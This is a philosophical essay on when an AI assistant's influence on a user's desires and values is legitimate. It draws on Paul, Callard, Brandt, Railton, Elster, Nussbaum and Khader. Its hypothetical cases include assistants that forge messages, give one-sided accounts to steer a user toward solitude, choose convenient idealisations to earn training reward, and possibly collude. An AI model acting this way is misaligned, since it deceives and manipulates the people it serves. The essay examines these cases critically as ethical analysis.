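Some bioethicists have proposed a system that would use data such as an unconscious patient's emails and social media posts to predict which treatment she would want. A similar system might detect that a woman watches many videos of babies. To predict from this how much she would value parenthood, it would need some generalisation, such as that people who watch these videos tend to enjoy being parents. Villiger concludes that the prediction will rest either on other people's experience of parenthood or on the woman's values about other things. It cannot rest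 on her value for parenthood, because she hasn't formed it yet.

This seems more convincing as a claim about whose values guide the choice than as a claim about accuracy. Villiger accepts that someone who has never eaten shellfish can rely on the fact that about 3% of people are allergic to it. It is not obvious why that person shouldn't also rely on the experience of people like her when she thinks about having children, as long as she remembers that she may be unusual.

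Villiger's final argument applies even if the system predicts perfectly how much the woman would value parenthood and how her other values would change. She would still have to decide how much her future preferences should count against her present ones, which is a normative question that no prediction can answer. In the adoption example, the system could supply every number in the table without supplying the weights. Villiger concludes that the rational option would remain undetermined. That goes slightly too far, because in some cases every reasonable weighting favours the same option. But when reasonable weightings favour different options, an assistant that announces the rational choice has set the weights itself.

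Villiger also considers a "digital twin", a model trained on a person's data and then altered as if it had become a parent. The person could talk to it to get to know her future self. He doubts that this would help more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her, since the twin would only imitate someone who had lived through the change.

### Working towards a value

Paul concentrates on the moment of decision, while Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) looks at the longer process by which people acquire values. A student may take a class in classical music although she does not yet hear much in it. She can't be acting on a love of the music, because she doesn't have it yet, but she would be disappointed if all she got was a good grade. Callard says that the student has a *proleptic* reason, one that rests on a partial grasp of a value she hopes to grasp better. As she listens and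 practises, she sees more of what she was aiming at and can adjust her efforts.

On this account, a change of values can be rational even though the student could not have calculated its worth beforehand, because she guides it by the understanding she has so far. Pettigrew's character Giang could be doing something similar. He values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail will change him. An AI could help someone like Giang, and he would direct the change himself. The man who came to love swimming, by contrast, was not working towards anything. His assistant pursued the change on his behalf and hid it from him.

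Callard's account explains how a person can change for a reason, but the value she is working towards may be a bad one. A recruit to a cult may sense that its teachings contain something she does not yet understand, and work hard to understand it. The cult itself may have given her that sense, as an AI companion could give its user the feeling that she is close to a deeper connection. Callard's account also leaves many acceptable changes unexplained, since people often come to love a place or a person without trying to.

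### Later approval and earlier consent

The simplest test of a change is whether the person approves of it afterwards. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a version of this test for nudges. By their "as judged by themselves" standard, a nudge is acceptable if the people it influences would judge themselves better off as a result, given full information, clear reasoning and time to think.

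Paul and Sunstein have since pointed out that this test goes wrong when a nudge changes what people value. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a reluctant man adopt a child. The man comes to love the child more than anything. When the government reveals what it did, he says he is glad, because he would not have adopted otherwise. Correcting his biases would not change his answer, since loving one's child is not a bias. He is also glad of the method, so asking about that as well as the child does not help either.

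Later approval is therefore not enough to show that a change was legitimate. Successful indoctrination produces approval too, just as advertising can make people approve of a consumer lifestyle. The test still detects changes that people come to resent, and it counts against an assistant if its users wish it had left them alone. But the better a system is at changing people, the weaker their approval is as evidence that the change was legitimate.

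Requiring people to agree to a change beforehand would rule out the adoption, but it would also rule out much good education. Few children ask to care about fairness, and a pupil who finds poetry boring may refuse the lessons that would teach her to love it. She could hardly give informed consent to acquiring a value she doesn't yet understand. So a change can be legitimate without prior consent, at least in children. One could still require consent from competent adults, but they too acquire values from books and friends without agreeing first.

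Consent is not sufficient either. If Paul is right, a person who agrees to a transformative change does not fully know what she is agreeing to. An assistant could also induce the consent before making the change, just as it could make a man stop minding manipulation before it forged any messages. And a person can agree to something that will be bad for him. For example, the man who would hardly value his life as a parent might agree to adopt. His consent might mean that nobody wronged him, but it would not make the change good for him.

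Consent beforehand and approval afterwards do not together guarantee that a change is good, since that man would give both. Pettigrew also considers both times, but he asks whether the person's *weighted* values favour the nudge before it and after it. By this test, the nudge is wrong in the unhappy case. In the happy case, the test implies that a government may nudge a man into adopting a child he does not currently want, provided it knows that he gives his later self enough weight. Many people will find that hard to accept, although Pettigrew stresses that such knowledge is difficult to get.

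Suppose the man has never decided how much his later self should count, and would favour his present self if he did. Pettigrew thinks the nudge is then wrong, because a government, or any other actor with great power over people's lives, should not be shaping what they want. He compares the nudge to putting party propaganda in schools. He does not object that the man would lack autonomy, since the man would endorse his new values on reflection. The objection about power would also apply to a company whose assistant advises millions of people every day, however pleased they were with the result.

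## Whether a desire must be rational or well informed to count

When a person's earlier and later desires conflict, we might ask which are better founded. Perhaps the desires that count are those she would have if she knew the facts and reasoned clearly. These may be her earlier desires, her later ones, or desires she never has. To apply this idea, we need to know what can be wrong with a desire.

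### What can be wrong with a desire

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a desire can be unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief. The person may want something that doesn't exist, or may be mistaken about how to get what she wants. The philosopher Bernard Williams later gave the example of a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol. If we tell him, he will stop wanting it. Hume would add that, strictly speaking, only the man's belief was unreasonable.

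Hume argued that desires, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything and so can't be true or false. He thought reason discovers what is true, so it can correct a desire only if the desire depends on a false belief. In his example, someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without making any mistake in reasoning.

Other philosophers think that some things are worth wanting, and that a desire is unreasonable if it doesn't match the worth of its object. According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, James Griffin held that it is reasonable to desire only what is valuable. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as much as anyone, except pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, although he knows how bad the agony will feel. He has no false beliefs, so his preference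 is not unreasonable on Hume's view, but it is on the other view, because agony is worth avoiding on any day.

The word "biased" therefore has two meanings. On Hume's view, a process that produces a desire is biased if it gives the person a distorted picture of the facts. On the other view, it is biased if it tends to make people want things more or less than those things deserve. An AI tutor that tells a boy the whole truth about collecting bottle tops, and leaves him wanting to devote his life to it, is unbiased in the first sense but probably biased in the second. A tutor that gets him to love Bach by telling him flattering lies about his musical ear is biased in the first sense but perhaps not in the second. We can check for the first kind of bias by comparing what the tutor said with the facts, but checking for the second requires a view about what is worth wanting.

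### Three tests

Hume's view seems too permissive about some induced desires. Suppose Tomas has many friends, and his AI assistant spends several weeks making the case for a solitary life. Everything it tells him is true. It describes hermits who were content and reminds him of evenings when his friends bored him, but it leaves out the hermits who gave up and the friend who sat with him in hospital. Tomas comes to want solitude for its own sake. His desire seems badly founded, even though he may not have acquired any false beliefs, except perhaps that he has heard both sides.

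Several philosophers and economists have tried to deal with such cases by asking what the person would want if he were better informed, which avoids assuming that anything is worth wanting in itself. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly and vividly represents to himself, at an appropriate time, all the information that could affect the desire. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that this information includes what the science of the person's day accepts, other facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. The reflection is "value-free", so nobody may tell Tomas that loneliness is bad, only what it is like and what it does to people.

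Brandt would call Tomas's desire for solitude irrational if it disappeared once he thought vividly about the hermits who gave up and about the night in hospital. If the desire survived, it would be rational even though a one-sided argument produced it. Brandt's test is restricted to the science of the day, and *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the philosopher Don Loeb's objection that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. If scientists discovered next year that long isolation damages the memory, Tomas's desire might become irrational, although solitude was just as bad for him before.

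The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in his behaviour, from his *true preferences*, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. This test adds two conditions to Brandt's that matter for Tomas. A careful reasoner would notice that he had heard only one side and ask about the other. And if the assistant made its case late at night, after Tomas had quarrelled with his friends, his mood may have helped persuade him. But it isn't obvious which mood is right, because he may understand solitude best when he is calm and alone, and friendship best when he is enjoying a party.

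On Peter Railton's account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Tomas's good is therefore what an idealised Tomas, acting as his adviser, would want the actual Tomas to want. This may differ from what the adviser wants for himself, because becoming fully informed may change a person's tastes. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems, but that doesn't make a hard mathematical problem good for the labourer. Similarly, an idealised Tomas might have learned to relish silence but still want the actual Tomas to keep wanting company, because he knows that the actual Tomas becomes miserable after two days alone.

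Whether a desire passes these tests depends only on how it, or its replacement, would fare in light of the facts, not on how it arose. The desire of the man whose assistant forged messages from a swimming club may pass, since he might still love to swim after learning about the forgeries. Tomas's desire passes if the facts his assistant left out would have made no difference to it. By these tests, then, both selective argument and lying can lead someone to a perfectly good desire.

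### Why correct a desire at all

Someone who bases a person's good on that person's desires needs a reason to prefer the desires the person would have if rational and well informed to the ones they actually have. David Enoch argued in 2005 that there isn't one. He pointed out that it makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct. Likewise, if our desires determine what is good for us, improved desires don't seem to be any more accurate about it.

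Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire can rest on an accurate or inaccurate idea of what the option would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure that toothpaste isn't affecting the taste of the first one. These precautions are meant to ensure that she responds to how the ice creams really taste, not that she chooses a correct flavour. Someone who wants an option because she has a mistaken idea of it does not, in one sense, want that option.

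This reply gives followers of Hume a good way to explain what is wrong with Tomas's desire. His assistant has given him a misleading impression of solitude by showing him an unrepresentative sample, so he wants solitude as he imagines it. The reply is more convincing about experiences than about other things people want. A woman who wants a distant species to survive doesn't want this because of how it would feel to her, although she too could be wrong about the facts.

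Enoch also thought that anyone who ties a person's good to his desires should start with his actual desires, because such theorists want a person's good to engage him as he is. Sobel answers that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and don't find their future enjoyment of the food alien just because they don't want it yet. Donald Hubin avoids hypothetical desires by counting only the intrinsic desires that people actually have. On his view, information helps people find the means to what they already want. This handles the case of the man with the petrol, but it gives no grounds for criticizing Tomas once he wants solitude for its own sake.

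### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Suppose what matters is what Tomas would want if he knew everything relevant. Velleman's objection to Brandt's test is that there is no neutral way to present the facts. A table of illness rates among people who live alone and a film of an old man making tea for one may both be accurate, but they are likely to affect Tomas differently. Telling him to represent the facts vividly doesn't settle whether to use the table or the film, or which to look at first.

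This objection is particularly serious when an AI presents the facts. Even if the assistant told Tomas everything, it could influence him by choosing which facts to give as numbers and which to tell as stories. One could reply that a desire counts only if it would survive every accurate presentation of the facts. That would protect Tomas from some tricks, but it might also disqualify desires we want to keep. A man who constantly pictured the bacteria in people's mouths might lose the desire to kiss his wife, but it would be strange to conclude that the desire was irrational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related criticism that Brandt's test confuses conditioning with deliberation, and so separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational ones from irrational ones.

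If the best way to learn about a life is to live it, a fully informed person would need to experience every life open to her. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that this approach is unworkable. For example, to compare all the first kisses she might have, a woman would have to experience each of them as someone who had never been kissed, which she could do only once.

She might instead forget each life before beginning the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But her judgements at different stages might conflict, and it is unclear why the final one should be correct. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a similar problem about personality. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains the problem by contrasting lives with flavours. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change one's tastes, but a person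 choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives might have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments leave room for a more modest test, based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* similarly rejects the assumption that an ideal judge must never make a mistake. It cites Stephen Campbell's suggestion that a ranking of lives, like our rankings of ice cream, could be accurate without being perfectly precise.

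These replies seem enough for many induced desires. Tomas can learn a lot about solitude by spending a month alone and talking to people who have tried it for longer. The replies help less when the choice is between becoming very different people, as with Arneson's pill, because even a rough comparison may depend on which of those people makes it.

### Why listen to the informed self

Even if the adviser could exist, Rosati doubts that people would have to care about its advice. A blunt woman's adviser would need to empathise with her friends to understand how her remarks hurt them. But if she lacks empathy, she may not care about its concern for them. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would like him to order the chocolate pie.

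Railton's test avoids part of this problem, because the adviser is supposed to recommend what suits the actual person. But Shemmer asks what standard the adviser uses to adjust its own tastes to hers. An adviser might want leisure for itself and a life of toil for her, and we would conclude that it was spiteful, not that toil was good for her. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would rule this out but make the test circular, because benevolence means wanting someone to do well, and the test was meant to define doing well.

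Shemmer also imagines a man whose informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and wants the actual man to convert too. From the actual man's point of view, converting would be unreasonable, even if he knows that his informed self would recommend it. Shemmer proposes that the informed self may give only advice that the actual person could in principle have reason to accept, perhaps because someone he reasonably trusts could see the justification. An AI then couldn't cite as its authority a superior version of Tomas whose advice the actual Tomas could have no reason to accept. But Shemmer argues that the resulting account no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being.

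One defence, along the lines of Beaulieu's reply to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, is that people's ideals are already part of what moves them. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her empathetic adviser is speaking for something she cares about. That seems right, but the defence doesn't apply to someone who has no such ideal. For her, the adviser may still be a useful source of facts about how her remarks affect people, but not an authority on what she should want.

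### Who chooses the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to these theories, thinks they face a more general problem. If what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value, we need to know which idealisation to use. Brainwashing can give almost anyone almost any values, so some procedures for changing her must not count as idealisation. But we can't rule out a procedure because it leads her away from the truth about value, since on these theories the right procedure determines that truth.

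One way to choose that Carlsmith considers is to give the person complete information and let the facts decide. He imagines that this would turn him into a being with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and can't explain why, whereas the present Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies. If Hume is right about reason, complete information also wouldn't tell this being how to settle a conflict between two things he wanted for their own sake.

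Alternatively, we could use the reflection procedure the person actually favours. But people are often undecided about how to reflect, just as they are about what they want. Some people would also choose badly, for example by locking in their present beliefs before learning anything that might upset them. We could correct such a choice by using the procedure the person would favour if she were idealised, but this is circular, like trying to find the best voting system by asking which one the best voting system would select. Her approval afterwards doesn't show that the procedure was a good one either, since brainwashing can also produce approval.

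The other difficulty is that being fully informed may not determine what a person would want. A person who reads the Stoics before she meets a libertarian may end up with different values from one who meets the libertarian first, even if both eventually read and hear the same things. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this must decide whether reading it would be part of becoming better informed or a way of losing her values. She can't settle the question by reading the novel, because she would then judge it as an egoist.

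One can hope that most reasonable ways of idealising a person lead to similar values. Even if they don't, they may agree on enough to be useful. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealised version of himself wants to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. Where idealised versions of a person disagree, he suggests that the person treat them as possible advisers and decide which to listen to. This decision partly creates the person's values, because there was no complete set to discover.

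This is an attractive way for a person to think about her own life, but it gives less guidance to someone trying to help her. If two equally good idealisations of Tomas disagree about solitude, his assistant has no basis for claiming that either one shows what he *really* wants. His own decision then carries more weight, and there is more reason to object if the assistant shaped it.

### Desires that began without reasons

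A simpler test would look at how a desire began, and count it only if it came from a rational process, meaning one that responds to reasons for wanting the thing. An assistant that used jingles and flattery would then give Tomas a desire with no claim on anyone. The trouble is that many ordinary desires began without reasons too. This suggests a *parity argument*:

1. Evolution, upbringing and chance produced hunger, people's love for those close to them, and most of their tastes, without responding to reasons for wanting these things.
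2. These desires count in deciding what is good for people.
3. So a desire can count even if it did not come from a rational process.
4. So the lack of a rational origin does not by itself disqualify a desire that an AI induced.

The second premise is hard to reject. A meal does a hungry man good even though natural selection gave him his appetite. A woman who grew up in Lisbon and loves the city would probably have loved Porto if her parents had moved there, but this does not make her attachment to Lisbon worthless. Hayek defended literature in a similar way, though he was asking whether a want must be original, not whether it must be rational.

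Someone who believes in real value could challenge the first premise. Eating keeps a person alive, so hunger may respond to something worth wanting even though the person didn't reason their way to it. This is plausible for hunger and fear of pain but less plausible for a preference for coffee over tea, and it doesn't explain why the woman loves Lisbon in particular. A defender of this view could add that liking coffee makes it worth drinking, but that would also be true if an AI had induced the liking.

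This conclusion allows that the cause of a desire can sometimes matter. As with advertising, a desire that a seller chose deserves a closer look, and an assistant may have wronged someone by producing it. But neither concern depends on whether the desire began without reasons, since a seller can also use good reasons for selfish purposes.

Others accept the parity argument and judge a desire by whether it survives reflection. Hunger survives, because learning about its evolutionary history doesn't make food less appealing. Love usually survives the discovery that one might have loved someone else. Carlsmith gives the example of a woman who feels passionately about a political cause but would give it up if she realised that she supported it only to impress a friend. On this view, the origin of a desire is one more fact to reflect on, and it matters when learning about it would change what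 the person wants.

This standard is better than requiring a rational origin, because it counts hunger and love but can still exclude many induced desires. But the result depends on the values a person reflects with. People judge their desires by their other desires and values, so an assistant that changes enough of these can produce a desire that survives any amount of reflection. Tomas might come to see his friends' concern as an attempt to control him, so that each of their objections confirmed his decision to leave. We could ask instead whether the desire would survive reflection by Tomas as he was before the assistant influenced him. That check is useful for an adult, but not for the girl whose AI companion has shaped her tastes since infancy, because she has no earlier values to reflect with.

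### Evolutionary debunking

The parity argument uses evolution to defend desires with no rational origin, but other philosophers use evolution to cast doubt on values. Dale and Saad (2024) give an example in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Philosophers who make *debunking arguments* treat natural selection like the pill. They claim that selection shaped our values without tracking the truth about what is valuable, so we are not justified in holding them.

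*Global* arguments of this kind target every value in some domain, such as morality, while *local* ones target particular values. One local argument is that people favour their own species because of tribal tendencies, not because they have noticed anything about its importance. An AI's influence could also support a local argument. If Tomas believes that solitude is a higher form of life, and discovers that his assistant would have argued just as well for the opposite, he has a reason to doubt that belief.

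The pill works by giving us reason to doubt that a belief is true, but a desire is not a belief. If Tomas merely likes being alone, as he likes coffee, there may be nothing to debunk. Dale and Saad make a similar comparison with etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk its rules by pointing out that different attitudes would have produced different ones, because we already think that attitudes settle them. So debunking threatens people who believe in real value more than it threatens followers of Hume.

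Dale and Saad point out that learning about the past can change a person's values even if there was never an independent truth for those values to track. Suppose that what is right depends on which of our attitudes would survive fully informed reflection. Someone may believe that wasting food is always wrong, but lose this attitude on learning how it evolved. On this theory, the facts about evolution would then be evidence against her belief.

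This makes selective debunking another way to influence someone. An assistant could tell Tomas, accurately, that he met his closest friends only because the school gave them neighbouring desks, and say nothing about the weeks of one-sided conversation behind his love of solitude. He might well come to value his friends less. But hardly any of his attachments would look impressive under this kind of scrutiny, and a process that applies it only to the ones it is meant to remove is biased even in Hume's sense. The soundness of debunking arguments is also controversial, and some philosophers reject them for a related reason, that they would undermine too many of our other beliefs.

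### Coherent extrapolated volition

If people's present desires are ignorant and changeable, perhaps a powerful AI should serve their idealised desires instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, made such a proposal in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, a helper who knows it is in box B should give him box B.

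Yudkowsky's proposal extends this from errors about boxes to errors about what to value. The AI would *extrapolate* what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that these extrapolated people shared, which is what makes the volition *coherent*, and hold back where their wishes conflicted or were too uncertain. It would also carry out the extrapolation in the way that people would want it to.

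The proposal has a clear advantage over serving whatever people say they want at the moment, because an AI could not satisfy it just by making them content. If Alice would be horrified by the soothing once she understood it, a fully informed Alice would presumably tell the assistant to stop. The requirement of agreement also allows for some indeterminacy. But *Against utilitarianism* notes that this kind of extrapolation closely resembles the theories of Brandt and Railton, so objections to those theories may also apply here. The last clause, about extrapolating as people would want, could also be called circular, unless it refers to what they want now.

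Another problem arises because an AI has to carry out the idealisation, and its choices can affect the result. Brandt and Railton had no reason to consider this, since the idealised person in their theories is imaginary and nobody gains from what he turns out to want. Suppose there are a hundred equally good ways to inform Tomas fully, differing only in the order and style in which he learns the facts. After sixty of them he would want to keep his friends, and after the other forty he would want solitude. If solitude is easier to provide, and the developers reward his assistant for satisfying a fully informed desire, training will favour choosing one of the forty. The assistant could then truthfully say that it was doing what a fully informed Tomas would want.

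Russell's worry about incentives also applies here, but the assistant can now succeed by choosing a convenient idealisation, without influencing Tomas. Requiring all hundred procedures to give the same answer would help, since the assistant would then have to leave the decision to him if they split sixty to forty. But if the assistant also decides which procedures belong in the hundred, it can leave out those that give a different answer. Somebody else therefore has to choose the procedures, preferably before anyone knows what answers they will give.

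Dale and Saad suggest a safeguard, designed for debunking arguments, that might also help here. Several AIs with different moral and philosophical outlooks would vote on what to do, and could act only if most or all of them agreed. An argument that misled one might not mislead the rest. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the AIs might collude or fall into groupthink, and that the approach assumes it is usually safer to do nothing for a while than to act wrongly. That assumption is doubtful for an assistant that talks to Tomas every day, since it may influence him whatever it does.

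It is also hard to check whether an extrapolation is correct. We can find out whether Fred is happy with box B by giving it to him, but a fully informed Tomas will never exist to confirm what an AI says he would want. We can partly check the AI's claim by telling the actual Tomas the facts that supposedly make the difference and seeing what he wants then. If he still wants to keep his friends, that is some evidence against the prediction that he would choose solitude. The evidence is much better if someone other than the assistant decides what to tell him.

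## Desires that adapt to what is available

Tomas's assistant changed what he wanted by talking to him, and his friends were still as available as before. Desires can also change because an option disappears. In Aesop's fable, a fox finds that he cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) calls a preference *adaptive* if it forms in response to what the person believes he can get.

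Elster used the fable against utilitarianism, which judges a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he was sure he couldn't have them, but a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping them from him. It is hard to justify excluding people from something on the grounds that they don't want it when the exclusion is the reason they don't.

The fox in the fable also has a false belief, since the grapes are not sour. In a preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton points out that the fox could have stopped wanting the grapes without making any mistake. Holton finds two reasons in Elster for denying that satisfying such a preference is good enough. One is that the theory can no longer guide decisions. Suppose a council is deciding whether to cut the evening bus that takes people to a choir. If it keeps the bus, the passengers will go on preferring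 the choir, and if it cuts the bus, they will come to prefer evenings at home. They will have what they prefer either way, so the council can't use their preferences to decide. The other reason is an intuition that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he adapted to going without them.

### Adapting, planning and learning

Elster objects to only some of the desires that respond to circumstances. In *character planning*, a person recognises that she can't have something and deliberately works on wanting it less, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommend. People also change their preferences by learning. In the 1982 version of his argument, Elster discusses a farm labourer who could earn more in a factory but prefers the countryside. If the labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to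 it. Elster suggests looking at what happens if he moves back, because a preference that came from resignation will reverse, while one that came from learning will usually last. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, because some addictions are irreversible too.

Elster gives more weight to the preferences of people who have learned about both lives by trying them. A government could even arrange for people to try the alternatives before choosing, but Elster sees a drawback. People brought up in the countryside every second year would choose with better information but have less character. A planned preference counts because the person decided to acquire it. Elster discounts the fox's preference because it comes neither from knowing more nor from any decision of his.

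It is harder to say what separates the fox from a Stoic, since both stop wanting what they can't have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster and rejects them all. Elster says the fox's change is purely causal, but the Stoic's has causes too. He says it is unconscious, but so is the way people come to want food and sleep. He also says a drive produces it, whereas a second-order desire guides the Stoic. Against this, Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to want to be obedient. This second-order desire leads her to unconsciously suppress her wish not to wash the dishes, which hardly makes her more autonomous.

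Colburn himself proposes that adaptive preferences involve *covert influence*, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. This fits the fox well. If he realised that he despised the grapes only because they were out of reach, he would find it hard to go on despising them, whereas the Stoic knows why she changed and can carry on. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at the resulting preferences, and argues that only character planning leaves a person with a coherent set. The fox's preferences do seem incoherent if he still loves ripe fruit but rejects these ripe grapes.

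These proposals help to explain why the fox is less autonomous than the Stoic, but they don't show that he is worse off. A Stoic fox would have enjoyed the grapes just as much, so Holton's intuition that the fox would have been better off with the grapes applies to both. If we discount only the covert change, our reason must be that the fox had no say in it rather than that he lost more by it.

### Contentment with deprivation

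The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people in severe poverty or under oppression. Sen wrote in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) about beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who take pleasure in small mercies because they have to keep going. He also cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health much less often than widowers, although widows were generally the more deprived group. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water and, until a government programme reached them, did not regard their situation as wrong. The argument they drew from such cases goes roughly as follows:

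1. People who live with severe deprivation for a long time often come to want little more than they have.
2. If satisfaction measured how well people fare, these people would be faring about as well as equally satisfied people who are healthy, educated and safe.
3. They are not faring as well.
4. So satisfaction is an unreliable measure of how well people fare.

The third premise needs a standard other than satisfaction. Sen and Nussbaum use *capabilities*, the things a person is really able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. By this standard, a woman without an education is deprived whether she stopped wanting one without noticing or trained herself not to want one. Their argument therefore applies to some planned preferences that Elster would accept, but not to every adaptation. Nussbaum's example is accepting that we can't fly, which leaves most of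 us better off. Flying is not among the capabilities she thinks every human being should have.

A defender of the desire-satisfaction theory could reply that these women still want things they lack. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes adaptation from *learned helplessness* and *learned worthlessness*, in which people keep their desires but come to believe that nothing they do will help, or that what they want doesn't matter. Someone in either state may tell an interviewer that she has no complaints even though her desires are unmet, which is a problem for surveys rather than for the theory. But if someone has lost the desires themselves, the defender has to accept that she is doing well or appeal to what she would want under better conditions.

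### In defence of adapting

Wanting what one can have has considerable advantages. Breakey points out that someone who wants the impossible will be disappointed, waste time and effort, and perhaps find the wanting itself unpleasant. A man who tells himself to get over a former lover is adapting to what is available, and his friends will probably encourage him. Breakey thinks that even ordinary efforts, such as burning old photographs, are deliberate enough to count towards autonomy, although they fall far short of a Stoic's training.

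The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. He counts such a preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. He asks whether she could "autonomously retain" it, however she acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game and would feel a deep loss if someone stopped her playing. Respecting Amy seems to mean respecting this preference, whatever we think of her parents.

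Bruckner's test deals well with Amy, who knows what her parents did and has other options. Like other tests that rely on reflection, it is less convincing for a woman who was taught in childhood to believe that she deserves less than her brothers, and who would still believe this when she reflected. Bruckner could say that her preference is rational given her beliefs, but that would not settle whether she is faring well when it is satisfied.

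Elizabeth Barnes raises a different objection in a 2009 article and in her book *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say that their lives are going well, and some say they would not want a cure. Other people often dismiss this as adaptation, which Barnes argues is usually circular reasoning. Everyone forms preferences within limits. A man may be glad to be a man although he can't bear children, and a gay man may be glad to be gay although his society makes his life harder. We don't normally explain away what they say. To treat disabled people differently, we must already believe that disability makes people worse off, and their testimony is some of the best evidence on that question.

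This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the word "adaptive" to discredit testimony. It shows that a person's contentment with restricted options is not enough to establish that she has adapted to something bad. Barnes does not claim that this never happens, but establishing it also requires independent evidence that the person lacks something worth having. Doctors can supply that evidence for the malnourished women in Nussbaum's example. For disability in general, Barnes argues that being disabled is not by itself bad for a person, though an unwelcoming society can make it so.

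### The charge of paternalism

If a contented person's preferences don't count because they are adaptive, someone else has to decide what is good for her. Critics therefore worry that the label licenses paternalism, especially when wealthy outsiders apply it to poor women. Those outsiders may also mistake a sensible compromise for a defect. For example, a wife may eat last to keep the goodwill of in-laws on whom she depends for a home, rather than because she thinks she deserves less food.

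Serene Khader tries to meet this charge in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) without giving up the concept. Roughly, she reserves the term "inappropriately adaptive" for preferences that meet three conditions:

- The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- She formed it under conditions that were bad for flourishing.
- We would expect her to give it up under better conditions.

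A person can meet the definition without being irrational or lacking autonomy. The wife who eats last may be reasoning well about poor options, and may have no such problem in the rest of her life. So the label is no reason to ignore what she says. Khader wants development workers to treat it as a suspicion and investigate it by talking to her. If they still think something is wrong, they should work with her to improve her conditions instead of forcing her to live differently.

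Khader's account answers the most objectionable form of the charge, because it separates having a poor preference from being a poor judge. It can also be tested. If the wife could count on a home and still chose to eat last, that would be evidence against the label. However, someone still has to decide what basic flourishing includes. Khader keeps the idea minimal and wants people from different cultures to work it out together, which reduces but does not remove the danger of imposing one group's values. If a list of basic goods included walking, Barnes's objection would apply to it.

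### When company becomes scarce

Suppose Maurice, who is seventy, sings in a choir. Over two years his closest friends die and the council cuts the evening bus. He starts talking to an AI companion, which he considers a poor substitute. A year later, when his niece asks whether he misses the choir, he says he would rather talk to the companion.

Maurice could have come to this preference in several ways. He may have told himself that the singers were always dreadful gossips, as the fox told himself that the grapes were sour. He may have concluded that the bus was not coming back and decided to make the most of what he had. Or he may have discovered that he enjoys conversations in which his poor hearing doesn't matter. His preference is equally satisfied in all three cases, but Elster would discount it only in the first.

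His niece could try Elster's test by driving him to the choir every week for three months. If he soon prefers the choir again, his preference for the companion was probably an adaptation to losing the bus. If he doesn't, he may have learned something about himself. But he may also have lost confidence with people during a year alone, or become attached to the companion, as participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want an AI more while liking it less. That trial didn't change how much human company participants had, so it is weak evidence about people who turn to a companion because they have nobody else.

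Nussbaum counts relationships with other people among the central capabilities, so on her view Maurice lacks something important as long as he has no way to see anyone, even if he wouldn't use one. She would want him to have the bus and would let him decide whether to take it. For Khader, much depends on what else is in Maurice's life. If he sees his niece most days, preferring the companion in the evenings is probably consistent with flourishing. If he goes for weeks without meeting anyone, there is reason to ask him about it and offer a lift, but not to take the companion away.

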